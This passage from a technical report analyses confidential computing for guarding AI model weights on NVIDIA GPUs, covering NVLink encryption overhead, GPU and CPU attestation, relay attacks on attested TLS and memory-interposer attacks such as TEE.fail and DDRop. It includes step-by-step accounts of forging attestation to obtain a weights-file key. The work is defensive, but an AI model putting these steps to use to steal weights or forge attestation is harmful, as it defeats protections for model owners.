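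The same October announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a customer rents a whole server and runs its operating system directly, without the cloud company's hypervisor. This may suit the Grace racks, because Grace CPUs have neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure owner stays outside the trust boundary, while the tenant's host software and administrators are inside it and must be trusted. A developer could therefore use this arrangement to keep weights from a cloud company, but not from a hospital that ran the host itself, because the hospital's administrators would be inside the boundary.

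Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first rack that NVIDIA has clearly advertised with encryption between all its GPUs. Customers can already rent the hardware from CoreWeave, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 1 October 2026). But press accounts of the encryption, such as VentureBeat's, repeat NVIDIA's own description, and the published tests by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean cover at most eight GPUs. A customer should therefore ask which driver release turns on the rack-wide mode and what evidence the rack provides that the mode is on.

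### Traffic between servers

NVLink encryption covers only traffic inside the server or rack. Large training runs and some serving systems also send data over a network, and that data may include weights. For example, a developer might train a model on one group of servers and copy the updated weights to another group that responds to users.

AI servers normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA listed it as incompatible with confidential mode in August 2025, and Asad and Grunseid found it still blocked with driver 595. The block helps keep the weights secret, because the host controls the network card and could otherwise use it to copy them from the GPU.

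When the GPUs are attached to different VMs, the first GPU sends the data encrypted to its own VM, which decrypts it and passes it over the network to the second VM. The second VM then sends it encrypted to its GPU. The GPU's confidential mode doesn't protect the data on the network, so software in the first VM has to encrypt the weights again before handing them to the network card, and software in the second has to check that it is talking to the right machine. If the developer forgets this encryption, the host can copy the weights from the network buffer even though every GPU is working as designed.

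This route is also slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s between a VM and a B200, so 140 GB would take 14 seconds to leave one GPU and 14 seconds to enter another, plus network time. That is acceptable for an occasional update but a serious obstacle to fully sharded training across servers, which moves the weights at every step. Asad and Grunseid expect inline encryption to allow direct transfers inside the protected boundary once both the GPU and the network card support it.

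### What encrypted NVLink costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested the same eight-GPU B200 server with protections on and off. Encryption cut NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 12 percent for transfers by the copy engines and by about 18 percent for transfers by the compute cores. By their measurements, all-reduces ran 16 percent slower and all-to-all exchanges 13 percent slower, although the two report both losses as 10 percent. Small writes from one GPU to another slowed the most, with the delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

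The effect on a whole model is smaller because GPUs spend only part of their time communicating. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3 percent when they divided the model over eight GPUs and by 1.5 percent over four. Four GPUs ran at 94 percent of the speed of eight, so using all eight brought little benefit.

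The performance loss is larger when prompts are long and answers are short. Processing a prompt sends activations for all its tokens across the links at once, while each step of generating an answer sends activations for only one token per conversation. In single runs on the same model, the loss was 14.4 percent with 256-token answers and 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers.

The loss also depends on how a developer divides the model. With tensor parallelism in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, the loss on MiniMax-M2.7 grew from 9 percent with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5 percent with 32,000-token prompts. On Qwen3.5-397B, which was run without dividing those layers, the loss fell from 11.1 percent to 1.9 percent as prompts grew longer.

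Training slowed more, by 13 percent for a model with 41 billion weights and 11 percent for one of about 43 billion that used expert parallelism. The first model's slowdown rose to 24 percent when part of the training used one-byte numbers, because the calculations took less time and communication took up more of each step. The tests did not include fully sharded training, where encryption is most valuable for the weights.

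The throughput losses NVIDIA measured for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server average 3.9 percent over 14 settings, so 96 percent of normal speed would be a fairer summary than the advertised 98. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected server without an option in the serving program SGLang that speeds up communication between GPUs, so a customer who normally uses that option might lose more speed by switching to confidential mode.

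The gentic.news article *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* gives a much larger figure, a 61 percent slowdown on Qwen3.5-397B. It attributes the slowdown to the loss of NVLink *multicast*, which lets a GPU send data once and have the switch copy it to several others. An AI system wrote the article, which credits a GitHub ticket from the account verdacloud but gives no driver version, number of GPUs or serving settings.

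The 61 percent loss is probably due more to unadapted software than to the lack of multicast, though Asad and Grunseid confirm that multicast is unavailable in confidential mode. On the same model, NVIDIA measured losses of at most 7.5 percent, and Asad and Grunseid measured at most 11.1 percent. On a single GPU, where multicast plays no part, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of up to 39 percent until they changed how the serving program copied finished tokens. On several GPUs, they also had to modify a combined operation that relied on multicast to run without it.

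The article also presents the missing feature as a permanent consequence of encryption. That is doubtful, because NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also list the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode, which doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic.

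## How does the weight owner check the GPU before releasing the key?

Encrypting the PCIe and NVLink traffic protects the weights only if the chip at the other end is a genuine GPU in confidential mode. A weight owner who has never seen the server can't trust the host to confirm this, so the owner asks the CPU and the GPU for signed reports and releases the key to the weights file only if both pass verification.

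### The check, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run the 70 GB model on one H100 in a hospital. The encrypted file is already on the hospital's disk, so the VM needs only the key.

1. **Challenge.** The developer's key-release service sends the confidential VM a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before. The answer has to include the nonce, so the host can't pass off an old report as a new one. For the GPU's challenge, Nertney specifies at least 128 random bits.
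2. **CPU report.** The CPU's security software signs a report on the VM. It contains *measurements*, which are hashes of the software the VM started with, and a short field that the VM fills in itself. The VM uses this field for the nonce and a hash of its public key.
3. **GPU report.** Software in the VM passes a challenge to the GPU through NVIDIA's driver. The GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings.
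4. **Checks.** The service verifies the signatures, asks whether the chip makers have revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with the values the developer accepts.
5. **Key release.** If everything passes, the service sends the file key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM.

The key-release service has to run somewhere the hospital doesn't control. In its documentation, NVIDIA uses Trustee, an open-source key broker, and tells customers to set it up in a trusted environment.

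The VM can instead create its own disk key and seal it in a virtual security chip, which returns the key only to the same VM in the same verified state. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's evaluation of Intel TDX with an H100 on Google Cloud, compares this design with an external key broker. The sealed key works without a network connection, but nobody outside the VM can later refuse to release it. A broker can refuse the next time the VM starts, although it can't take back a key it has already sent.

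### How the GPU proves its identity

During manufacturing, NVIDIA permanently burns a different private key into the fuses of each GPU. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. Customers can't check that those copies were destroyed, and anyone who had a surviving copy could sign reports for a GPU that didn't exist.

The GPU signs reports with an *attestation key*, which it derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, as Gu and colleagues describe. The fused identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, not the reports themselves. Different firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key, so a thief who extracted the key through a flaw in one firmware version shouldn't be able to sign reports as the fixed version.

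Five certificates connect a report to NVIDIA: the attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root certificates, in that order. Each certificate after the first certifies the key that signed the one before it. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the rest. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate that makes a false chain appear valid, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy.

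The verifier also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. For example, if NVIDIA learned that a thief had extracted one GPU's identity key, it could revoke that GPU's certificate, and reports signed with the stolen key would then fail verification.

### What the GPU measures

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each one gives the type of measurement, its size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.

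The verifier needs known good values to compare the hashes with. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads two signed lists of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. It checks the signatures on both lists and then compares each record in the report with the allowed values. Gu and colleagues write that a single mismatch makes the verifier conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state.

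NVIDIA's online service may be more lenient. Nertney describes a policy step in which the verifier can accept a GPU even though some measurements don't match, if the reason is known. A weight owner who uses the service should therefore check the individual results as well as the overall one.

Despite their name, the "driver" values are measurements of the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not of the driver itself. A malicious driver could therefore load genuine firmware, obtain a perfect GPU report and then copy the weights. A customer asked about these values in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and CENSUS answers much of the question in its evaluation.

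Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU side. CENSUS suggests Linux features such as dm-verity, which checks a disk against a known hash, or IMA, which records hashes of files as the system uses them. Measuring only the kernel and its start-up files isn't enough if the VM later loads a driver from an unchecked disk.

### NVIDIA's service or a local check

A weight owner can send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which does all the checks and returns a signed result called a token. The owner can also run a local verifier. It compares the report with reference values locally but, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, still fetches those values and the revocation status from NVIDIA. The local GPU verifier that Intel offers with its own attestation service also depends on NVIDIA for this data.

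For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that stores this data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

| Method | Who compares the measurements | What NVIDIA supplies during the check | Main extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's online service | NVIDIA | The signed result | An intruder at the service approves a bad GPU |
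| Local verifier | Software the customer runs | Reference values and revocation status | Someone alters the verifier |
| Trust Outpost | Software on the customer's premises | Nothing, if the stored data is complete | The stored data is out of date |

The owner has to trust NVIDIA with any of these methods, since NVIDIA made the chip and signs the reference values. With the online service, NRAS, the owner also has to trust the computers that issue the tokens. A local verifier avoids this, but only if it runs where the host can't alter it. NVIDIA ranks the online service first in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, but that ranking is debatable for this reason.

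NVIDIA's quick-start instructions have the user run the local verifier inside the confidential VM, so the result is only as reliable as the VM. A developer with the necessary skills would do better to have the VM send them the raw GPU report and to verify it on their own computer.

To guard against replay, the online service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same nonce for the same GPU. But Nertney explains that each server instance keeps this record in its own memory, so another instance might accept the repeated request. The owner should choose a fresh nonce for each check and confirm that the response contains it.

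Checking the GPU offline makes revocation less reliable. Suppose NVIDIA finds that one firmware version lets the host read GPU memory, and revokes the reference list for that version on Monday. A site that last updated its data on Sunday will still accept the flawed firmware. Old data can also make the check reject new firmware, but that doesn't expose the weights. A hospital that wanted the weights could leave the data out of date on purpose, so the developer should set a maximum age for it.

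The verification software can also become outdated. NVIDIA ended support for its older Python attestation tools on 15 September 2026, and they no longer receive security fixes. Their replacement is written in C++.

### Who enforces the result?

The key-release service, not the GPU, decides whether the GPU has passed the check, and that decision protects the weights. Software inside the VM controls a second switch on the GPU.

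Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU agree on session keys while the driver is loading, before the verifier requests the attestation report. Asad and Grunseid describe a stricter arrangement, in which the GPU releases those keys only after the attestation chain passes. Gu and colleagues' account is better evidence because Asad and Grunseid measured speed and didn't test attestation. Asad and Grunseid may have been thinking of the switch, which blocks work until someone turns it on.

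The switch is called the *ready state*. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its current tools, the GPU does not become ready automatically after attestation. The user or the server's management software has to run a command first. Google Cloud tells customers to run the same command after each reboot.

The published command only sets the state to 1 and includes no report or token. An administrator inside the VM could apparently run it without checking anything, and a start-up script could do so every time. The ready state therefore helps prevent accidents, such as starting work before a check has finished, but gives little protection against a dishonest administrator in the VM. CENSUS adds that the state doesn't appear in the GPU's attestation report, so the developer can't use the report to confirm it.

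Withholding the key to the weight file protects the weights much better than refusing to set the GPU to ready. A hospital administrator who set the GPU to ready without a valid attestation report would have a working GPU but couldn't decrypt the weights.

Once the GPU has passed the check, the host can't replace it undetected during the same session. The session keys exist only in the VM and that GPU, and Nertney writes that the GPU won't start another session until a reset has wiped its memory. After a reset or a reboot, the VM should repeat the whole check. NVIDIA's operations guide warns against setting the ready state back to 0 after attestation, because the driver then fails to load until someone resets the entire VM.

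### What a valid report proves

A valid GPU report proves that a genuine NVIDIA chip signed it, that the chip was running firmware on NVIDIA's list, and that confidential mode was on. This rules out an imitation GPU, a firmware version the owner no longer accepts, and the developer mode that turns protections off.

The attestation report doesn't prove where the machine is or who holds it. An H100 can still produce a valid report after a thief has moved it out of a guarded data centre. The report does identify the individual chip, so the weight owner could check that chip against a list of GPUs at an approved site. But the list would probably come from the server operator, whom the owner is trying not to trust.

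A valid report also doesn't prove that the firmware is free of flaws, only that it is the firmware NVIDIA published.

The GPU check depends on the CPU report, which has similar limits. According to CyberInsider, researchers have forged Intel reports with a key stolen from a CPU, and *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that forges AMD reports.

### The missing link between the two reports

Neither report proves that this GPU is attached to this VM. Intel or AMD vouches for the VM and NVIDIA vouches for the GPU, but the host controls which devices are connected.

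The hospital could run a genuine H100 in confidential mode on one server and give the VM on another server a GPU with confidential mode off. Malicious software in the VM could then send the developer's challenge to the H100 and return its valid report. If the developer checked only the GPU report, or accepted a CPU report that didn't cover this software, the VM would receive the key and could load the weights onto the unprotected GPU.

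An honest driver prevents this, because it agrees on session keys only with a GPU that can prove its identity and then requests the report from the same GPU. The link between the reports therefore depends on software in the VM. Intel's documentation likewise says that trust in the GPU relies on the CPU's protected environment. This dependence makes it more important for the CPU report to cover the NVIDIA driver and the program that collects the GPU report.

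The VM could make the link easier to check by putting a hash of the GPU report in the CPU report, in the field that the VM fills in. The developer would then know which GPU report that VM had selected, but would still be relying on the VM's software to choose the right GPU.

Inline PCIe encryption could link the GPU to the VM more securely, because the CPU's security software authenticates the GPU. The CPU could then sign a statement naming both the GPU and the VM, so a malicious driver couldn't substitute a report from another server. The developer's verifier would need to be able to check this evidence, and servers that still use bounce buffers don't provide it.

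### The test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried the whole procedure in April 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines. Intel's attestation service was supposed to check the CPU and GPU together, but this didn't work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems. CENSUS therefore linked the checks itself:

1. A client, in the role of the weight owner, sent the VM a nonce.
2. The VM created a new key pair and a certificate. It put the nonce and a hash of the certificate in its CPU report.
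3. The client checked the report, then opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the VM was using the same certificate.
4. The VM created a second nonce, obtained the GPU's report and sent it to NVIDIA's online service.
5. The VM returned NVIDIA's token over the encrypted connection. The client checked the token and uploaded its work to the same server.

This worked. The client first used the CPU report to establish which software the VM was running, then relied on that software to check the GPU. The client also relied on the VM to ensure that the GPU report was fresh, because the VM chose the second nonce. A weight owner could remove that dependence by supplying both nonces.

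CENSUS could reproduce only some of the CPU measurements. It rebuilt a VM image and matched one of the boot measurements. It also rebuilt the Intel program that signs the CPU reports and got the same hash. But Intel then had no equivalent process for rebuilding the TDX module, and Google had not published the source code of the VM's firmware. A client could confirm that the module and firmware were the expected versions, but not what their code did.

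The evaluation also found that Intel has more power over CPU reports than NVIDIA says it keeps over GPU reports. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies each CPU's reports, so it could sign an altered report that would pass the normal checks. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a developer whose threat model includes Intel or a government that could compel Intel can't dismiss the possibility.

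While testing Intel's online service, which returns a signed token much like NVIDIA's, CENSUS also found a bug and reported it to Intel. CENSUS recommends comparing each token with the original report, because otherwise the client trusts the service instead of the hardware.

NVIDIA's deployment guide specified driver 550, and when CENSUS installed the newer driver 565, the VM's kernel crashed. Accepting only recent drivers is a good way for weight owners to defend against known flaws, but those drivers may not run.

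### Attested connections that reach the wrong machine

The file key has to reach the VM over a network that the host may control. TLS, the protocol that secure websites use, encrypts the connection and lets the client check the server's certificate. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report, which lets the client also check that the connection ends inside a confidential VM running the expected software.

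*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) shows that common versions of attested TLS don't guarantee this. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to analyze seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Some methods put the client's nonce in the report, some used the server's public key, and others combined several values. None of the seven prevented a *relay attack*.

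The thief first needs the private key that a genuine VM uses for TLS. When the developer tries to connect to that VM, the thief's computer answers instead, using the stolen key. It forwards the developer's nonce to the genuine VM, which returns a valid report containing the nonce and the expected public key. Every check passes, and the developer sends the file key to the thief.

A *diversion attack* redirects a connection meant for one server to another, compromised machine. Sardar and colleagues treated diversion and relay as separate problems, and analysed relay on a model in which they had already fixed diversion. News coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) conflates the two.

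The relay attack is harder because it requires a stolen TLS key. A thief who can take that key from a VM can perhaps take the weights too, but the relay attack would still help a thief who got the key before the weights arrived, or from a VM that never receives them. Sardar and colleagues also note that a thief could guess the key if the VM generated it from poor random numbers. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random values while signalling success, though they don't claim that it broke any particular attested TLS product.

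The relay flaw in Cocos AI (CVE-2026-33697), an open-source system for confidential AI, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on CPU protections, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is less useful to a weight owner because severity scores are lower for attacks that need physical or administrator access, and a hostile server operator already has both.

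CENSUS's procedure relied on the same two values as Cocos AI's original design, a nonce and the server's key, although it didn't put the report inside the TLS handshake. Someone who stole the VM's TLS key could therefore have impersonated the VM under CENSUS's procedure too.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake and including in the report a secret that only the two ends of that connection share. In a relay attack, the developer shares this secret with the thief's computer. The genuine VM doesn't have it and can't include it in a report, so the developer's check fails.

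The companies' replies mostly accept the finding but disagree about how broadly it applies. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says a new design ties the report more closely to the connection and fixes the original flaw. Sardar and colleagues doubt that attestation during the handshake can ever protect later application data on its own. Privasys, another supplier, archived its handshake method in September 2026 and moved to attestation after the handshake.

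Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the problem affects one way of linking attestation to a network connection and doesn't break confidential computing as a whole. That is fair for the GPU, because the attack doesn't defeat NVIDIA's encryption or forge a GPU report. But a developer who sends the file key to the wrong computer still loses the weights. Anjuna recommends completing attestation before sending any secrets, which helps only if no machine other than the one the developer checked can then receive them.

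In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's AI system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a product for running confidential containers, as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed the flaw as affecting versions before 1.16.0. A weight owner who releases keys through Contrast should therefore require version 1.16.0 or later.

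## Can someone with physical access to the server get the weights?

Someone with physical access can probably get the weights if they also control the host's software. The easiest target is the CPU's memory, which researchers have attacked with equipment costing less than $1,000. They didn't steal a model, but they demonstrated most of the steps to getting the key for the weights file. The GPU's memory holds the weights unencrypted but is much harder to tap.

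| Place to tap | What an attacker would look for | Protection | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Keys, and weights on their way to the GPU | Encryption by the CPU, without protection against old data | Low: cheap equipment and a few minutes at the server |
| PCIe bus | Weights while the model loads | AES-GCM encryption | Recording is easy, but the recording is unreadable without the session keys |
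| NVLink | Mostly activations, but weights in some kinds of training | None on Hopper, hardware encryption on eight-GPU Blackwell servers | High on Hopper, because the attacker would have to modify circuit boards |
| GPU memory | All the weights | The chip package and the GPU's access controls, but no encryption | Very high |

### Why CPU memory is easier to attack than the PCIe bus

Giving each PCIe message a fresh initialization vector and counting the messages adds little overhead, because they arrive once and in order. A processor reads and rewrites its memory in any order, so it would have to keep a separate count for every small block and check that count on every read.

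Intel once used stronger encryption of this kind in SGX, its older technology for protecting single programs. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that early SGX covered at most 256 MB of memory, while server chips often have to encrypt terabytes. Encrypting that much memory with the stronger method would slow the machine too much.

Today's server chips instead use *deterministic* encryption, which means the same data written to the same place under the same key always produces the same encrypted data. They also don't check *freshness*, meaning whether memory holds the latest value written to it. An attacker can therefore learn something about the data by watching for repeated encrypted values, or get the processor to accept old data as current.

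### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks published in autumn 2025 exploited these weaknesses on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Both used an interposer between a memory module and the processor.

WireTap uses a passive interposer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, the WireTap team needed less than $1,000 of hardware and 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign false SGX reports. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions, and received its master secret.

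Battering RAM uses a $50 interposer that changes what the processor reads. The device behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or restore its old contents. The attack works against SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

Most H100 servers use DDR5, the newer type of memory, so neither attack applied to them directly.

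### TEE.fail

A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company extended WireTap to DDR5 in October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that its interposer set-up cost less than $1,000 in second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. According to Goodin, one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase and the attack takes three minutes.

The interposer can read only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least 16 for TDX. The attacker therefore also needs control of the host's operating system to put the right data on that channel and pause the protected program at the right moments.

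Chuang and colleagues went after the Provisioning Certification Key, which vouches for the keys that sign a CPU's attestation reports. A protected Intel program holds it and leaks it while making a signature:

1. The program picks a one-time secret number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it handles *k* a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed result for each group of bits.
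2. The table of results is small. With groups of four bits, for example, it would have only 16 entries. Because the encryption is deterministic, the attacker can build a dictionary of the entries' encrypted forms.
3. The attacker watches which encrypted entry the program uses at each step. Every match gives away the next few bits of *k*.
4. Once the attacker has all of *k*, ordinary algebra gives the private key *d*. For a signature (*r*, *s*) on a message with hash *h*, *d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*, where *n* is a public constant.

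The attack needed only one signature. The machines were fully updated and had the best rating from Intel's attestation system, "UpToDate", so a weight owner who rejected every outdated server would still have accepted them.

With the stolen key, the team could sign reports describing any software they liked. They could do this on any computer, even one without an Intel CPU or a confidential VM.

The AMD result was narrower. AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides a VM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because researchers had earlier found keys by watching that memory from software. The feature does not hide the memory from a device attached to the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the encryption library OpenSSL while it ran inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's code took the same time whatever the key was, but the encrypted values in memory still revealed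 the key.

These keys belonged to software in the VM and were not the key AMD's processor uses to sign reports. But if the VM used such a key for its TLS connections, a thief could still put the weights at risk by obtaining the file key with the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues described.

### Why breaking the CPU was enough

Chuang and colleagues tested the stolen Intel key on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in confidential VMs. They ran two applications without any hardware protection, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation.

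For the NVIDIA check, the researchers used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. This worked because neither report proves that a particular GPU is attached to a particular VM. They didn't extract a key from any GPU, alter its firmware or read its memory, and Goodin quotes them as saying they didn't even own one.

A hospital that already had the encrypted 70 GB file could use the same method to get the model:

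1. It extracts the certification key from one Intel CPU.
2. When the developer's key-release service sends a challenge, an ordinary program answers with a forged CPU report. The report lists exactly the software the developer approved, along with the program's own public key.
3. The program passes the GPU challenge to a real H100 in confidential mode and returns its valid report.
4. The service finds nothing wrong and sends the file key.
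5. The hospital decrypts the file. It doesn't need to attack the GPU, because it has the weights before any GPU does.

Tying the GPU's report to the CPU's would stop an attacker from using a GPU report from another machine, as long as the CPU hadn't been compromised. It wouldn't help here, because an attacker who can sign any CPU report can also include the expected link in it.

If the key-release service accepts any up-to-date Intel CPU, the thief can tap one outside the server that runs the model. They can buy a server, extract its key at home and answer the developer's challenge from there. They still need a copy of the encrypted file and a connection to the service, but because they never go to the model's data centre, guards there wouldn't prevent the attack.

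Reading the weights from the memory bus would be much harder with this method. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the attack as building a dictionary for low-entropy data (data with few possible values). A 16-byte block of the 70 GB model holds 16 weights and could in principle take any of 2¹²⁸ values, far too many for a dictionary. The interposer would also see only one channel's share of the traffic. Attestation keys are the better target because a thief can recover them in small, guessable pieces.

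### DDRop, a newer attack

In September 2026, a second group published an attack that can read a VM's memory directly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the missing freshness check. Its interposer, which costs $159 in parts, makes the memory module silently discard selected writes. The processor then reads back the old contents, which still decrypt correctly.

TEE.fail had to slow down the memory bus, which an operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed. The attacker needs one short visit to install the device and does everything else in software.

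The group demonstrated two ways to use this against Intel TDX. In both, they dropped the writes that Intel's firmware uses to clear a new page table, which maps a VM's addresses to physical memory. Data the attacker had prepared stayed in place and let the attacker's own VM reach any physical address.

- **Reading a victim's memory.** The attacker corrupts the encrypted settings of another VM. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning on debug mode, in which the hypervisor can copy the VM's memory in plain form. The attacker then restores the settings, and the victim's attestation looks normal.
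- **Forging a report.** The attacker starts a VM with a backdoor and overwrites its recorded measurement with that of an approved VM. Intel's firmware then signs a report containing the false value.

Debug mode would expose whatever part of the model the VM was holding, and the file key if it was still in memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers demonstrated this only under TDX's default setting, logical integrity. TDX also has a stricter setting, cryptographic integrity, which prevents one VM from tampering with another's data. It doesn't prevent the forged report, because an attacker forging a report tampers only with their own VM. The stricter setting is the better choice for a weight owner, but it wouldn't stop a hospital from obtaining the file key.

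DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, where it can make a VM keep using out-of-date data. De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to have forged attestation only for Intel.

### "Out of scope"

Intel said that TEE.fail didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its bulletin on an attack reported by members of the Battering RAM team.

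An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller memory protection would make servers significantly more expensive to run. That is a fair reason for the design, since most cloud customers worry more about hackers than about their provider's technicians. But it also effectively confirms that the product doesn't cover weight owners who don't trust the operator. HD Moore, a security researcher quoted by Goodin, was surprised by the exclusion of physical attacks because he considers physical access "the entire point".

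AMD sometimes releases fixes for attacks it calls out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and could let someone run their own code on the AMD Security Processor. AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025. Deterministic encryption is harder to fix because it is part of the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, so they expect attacks that exploit deterministic encryption to keep working for the foreseeable future.

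Software can reduce the leak by storing a changing counter next to secret data, so that the same secret never produces the same encrypted block twice. The version Goodin describes adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data. That doubles the memory needed, which is acceptable for keys but would make a 70 GB model take up 140 GB. It also doesn't provide the missing freshness, so it wouldn't stop DDRop.

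NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Gu and colleagues say its threat model inherits Intel's and AMD's assumptions, which would put memory interposers out of scope. But Nertney and Mandakolathur list stopping leaks through DDR interposers as one of NVIDIA's goals. Goodin also found NVIDIA claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

NVIDIA responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. This isn't very reassuring, because TEE.fail forges TDX's reports. NVIDIA promised more details once the research was out, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have published those details or a fix.

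### Locked doors and lists of approved CPUs

AMD also pointed to the other layers of security in modern data centres. Goodin agrees that physical protection at Amazon, Microsoft and Google is extremely strong and makes an attack like TEE.fail much harder. This security helps most against outsiders and individual employees, but it can't protect a weight owner from the cloud company, because the guards work for that company. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways to get access: through a rogue contractor, by tampering with a server during delivery, or through a government order to the company.

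The weight owner also has to know that the server is in the guarded building, and attestation can't confirm that. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that users can't know whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

One remedy is for the key-release service to keep a list of approved CPUs. It would then refuse a report signed with a key from a CPU that the thief had bought, so the list is well worth having for a developer using a large cloud company. Chuang and colleagues say some blockchain services are adopting either such lists or checks that a machine is in a known cloud.

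A list helps much less if the thief runs one of the approved machines. The developer would have to put the hospital's CPU on the list, and the hospital could then extract that CPU's key or use DDRop on it. Rejecting forged reports also doesn't protect other secrets in memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from Secret Network's protected program and used it to get the network's master key, without using the stolen Intel key. Meta told Goodin that its WhatsApp system had protections against impersonated servers, but it didn't dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

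A weight owner who controls the site faces less risk from physical attacks. If a developer runs the model in its own building, a hacker who takes over the hypervisor remotely can't attach an interposer. The developer still has to worry about its own technicians and about tampering before delivery, but it can vet staff, inspect the memory modules and keep records of who opens each server. It can't do any of this in the hospital's server room unless the hospital cooperates.

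### Why GPU memory is harder to probe

DDR5 modules plug into slots, so anyone who can open the server can pull one out and put an interposer underneath. The H100's high-bandwidth memory is instead built into the GPU package, where its five stacks sit beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, with contacts about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, and each line carries roughly five billion bits per second. An attacker would have to open the package, connect to enough of those lines and keep the GPU working while it ran the model.

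This reasoning suggests that the attack would be difficult, but it isn't based on a test. People once thought that tapping DDR memory needed a well-funded laboratory too, and it turned out to cost less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate. Cheap second-hand instruments brought that cost down, but they wouldn't let an attacker open a GPU package without breaking it.

In a *cold-boot attack*, the attacker restarts the machine and reads what is left in memory, which avoids having to probe a running chip. This is possible because memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, and for longer if cooled. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, warns that the attack could work on a GPU if its memory survived a reset. It adds that many research designs do not clear memory between uses.

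Cooling an H100 would preserve the weights in its memory, but the attacker could read that memory only after the firmware had wiped it. An attacker can move a DDR module to another machine, but would have to cut the H100's memory stacks out of the package while they still held their data.

For the CPU, AMD says SEV-SNP can protect against cold-boot attacks on main memory, because a module removed from the server contains only encrypted data. The GPU stores the weights unencrypted, so destroying its session keys doesn't make them unreadable. Their protection depends on the wipe, and a firmware flaw that let an attacker skip it could leave the whole 70 GB model readable.

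## Can side channels leak weights?

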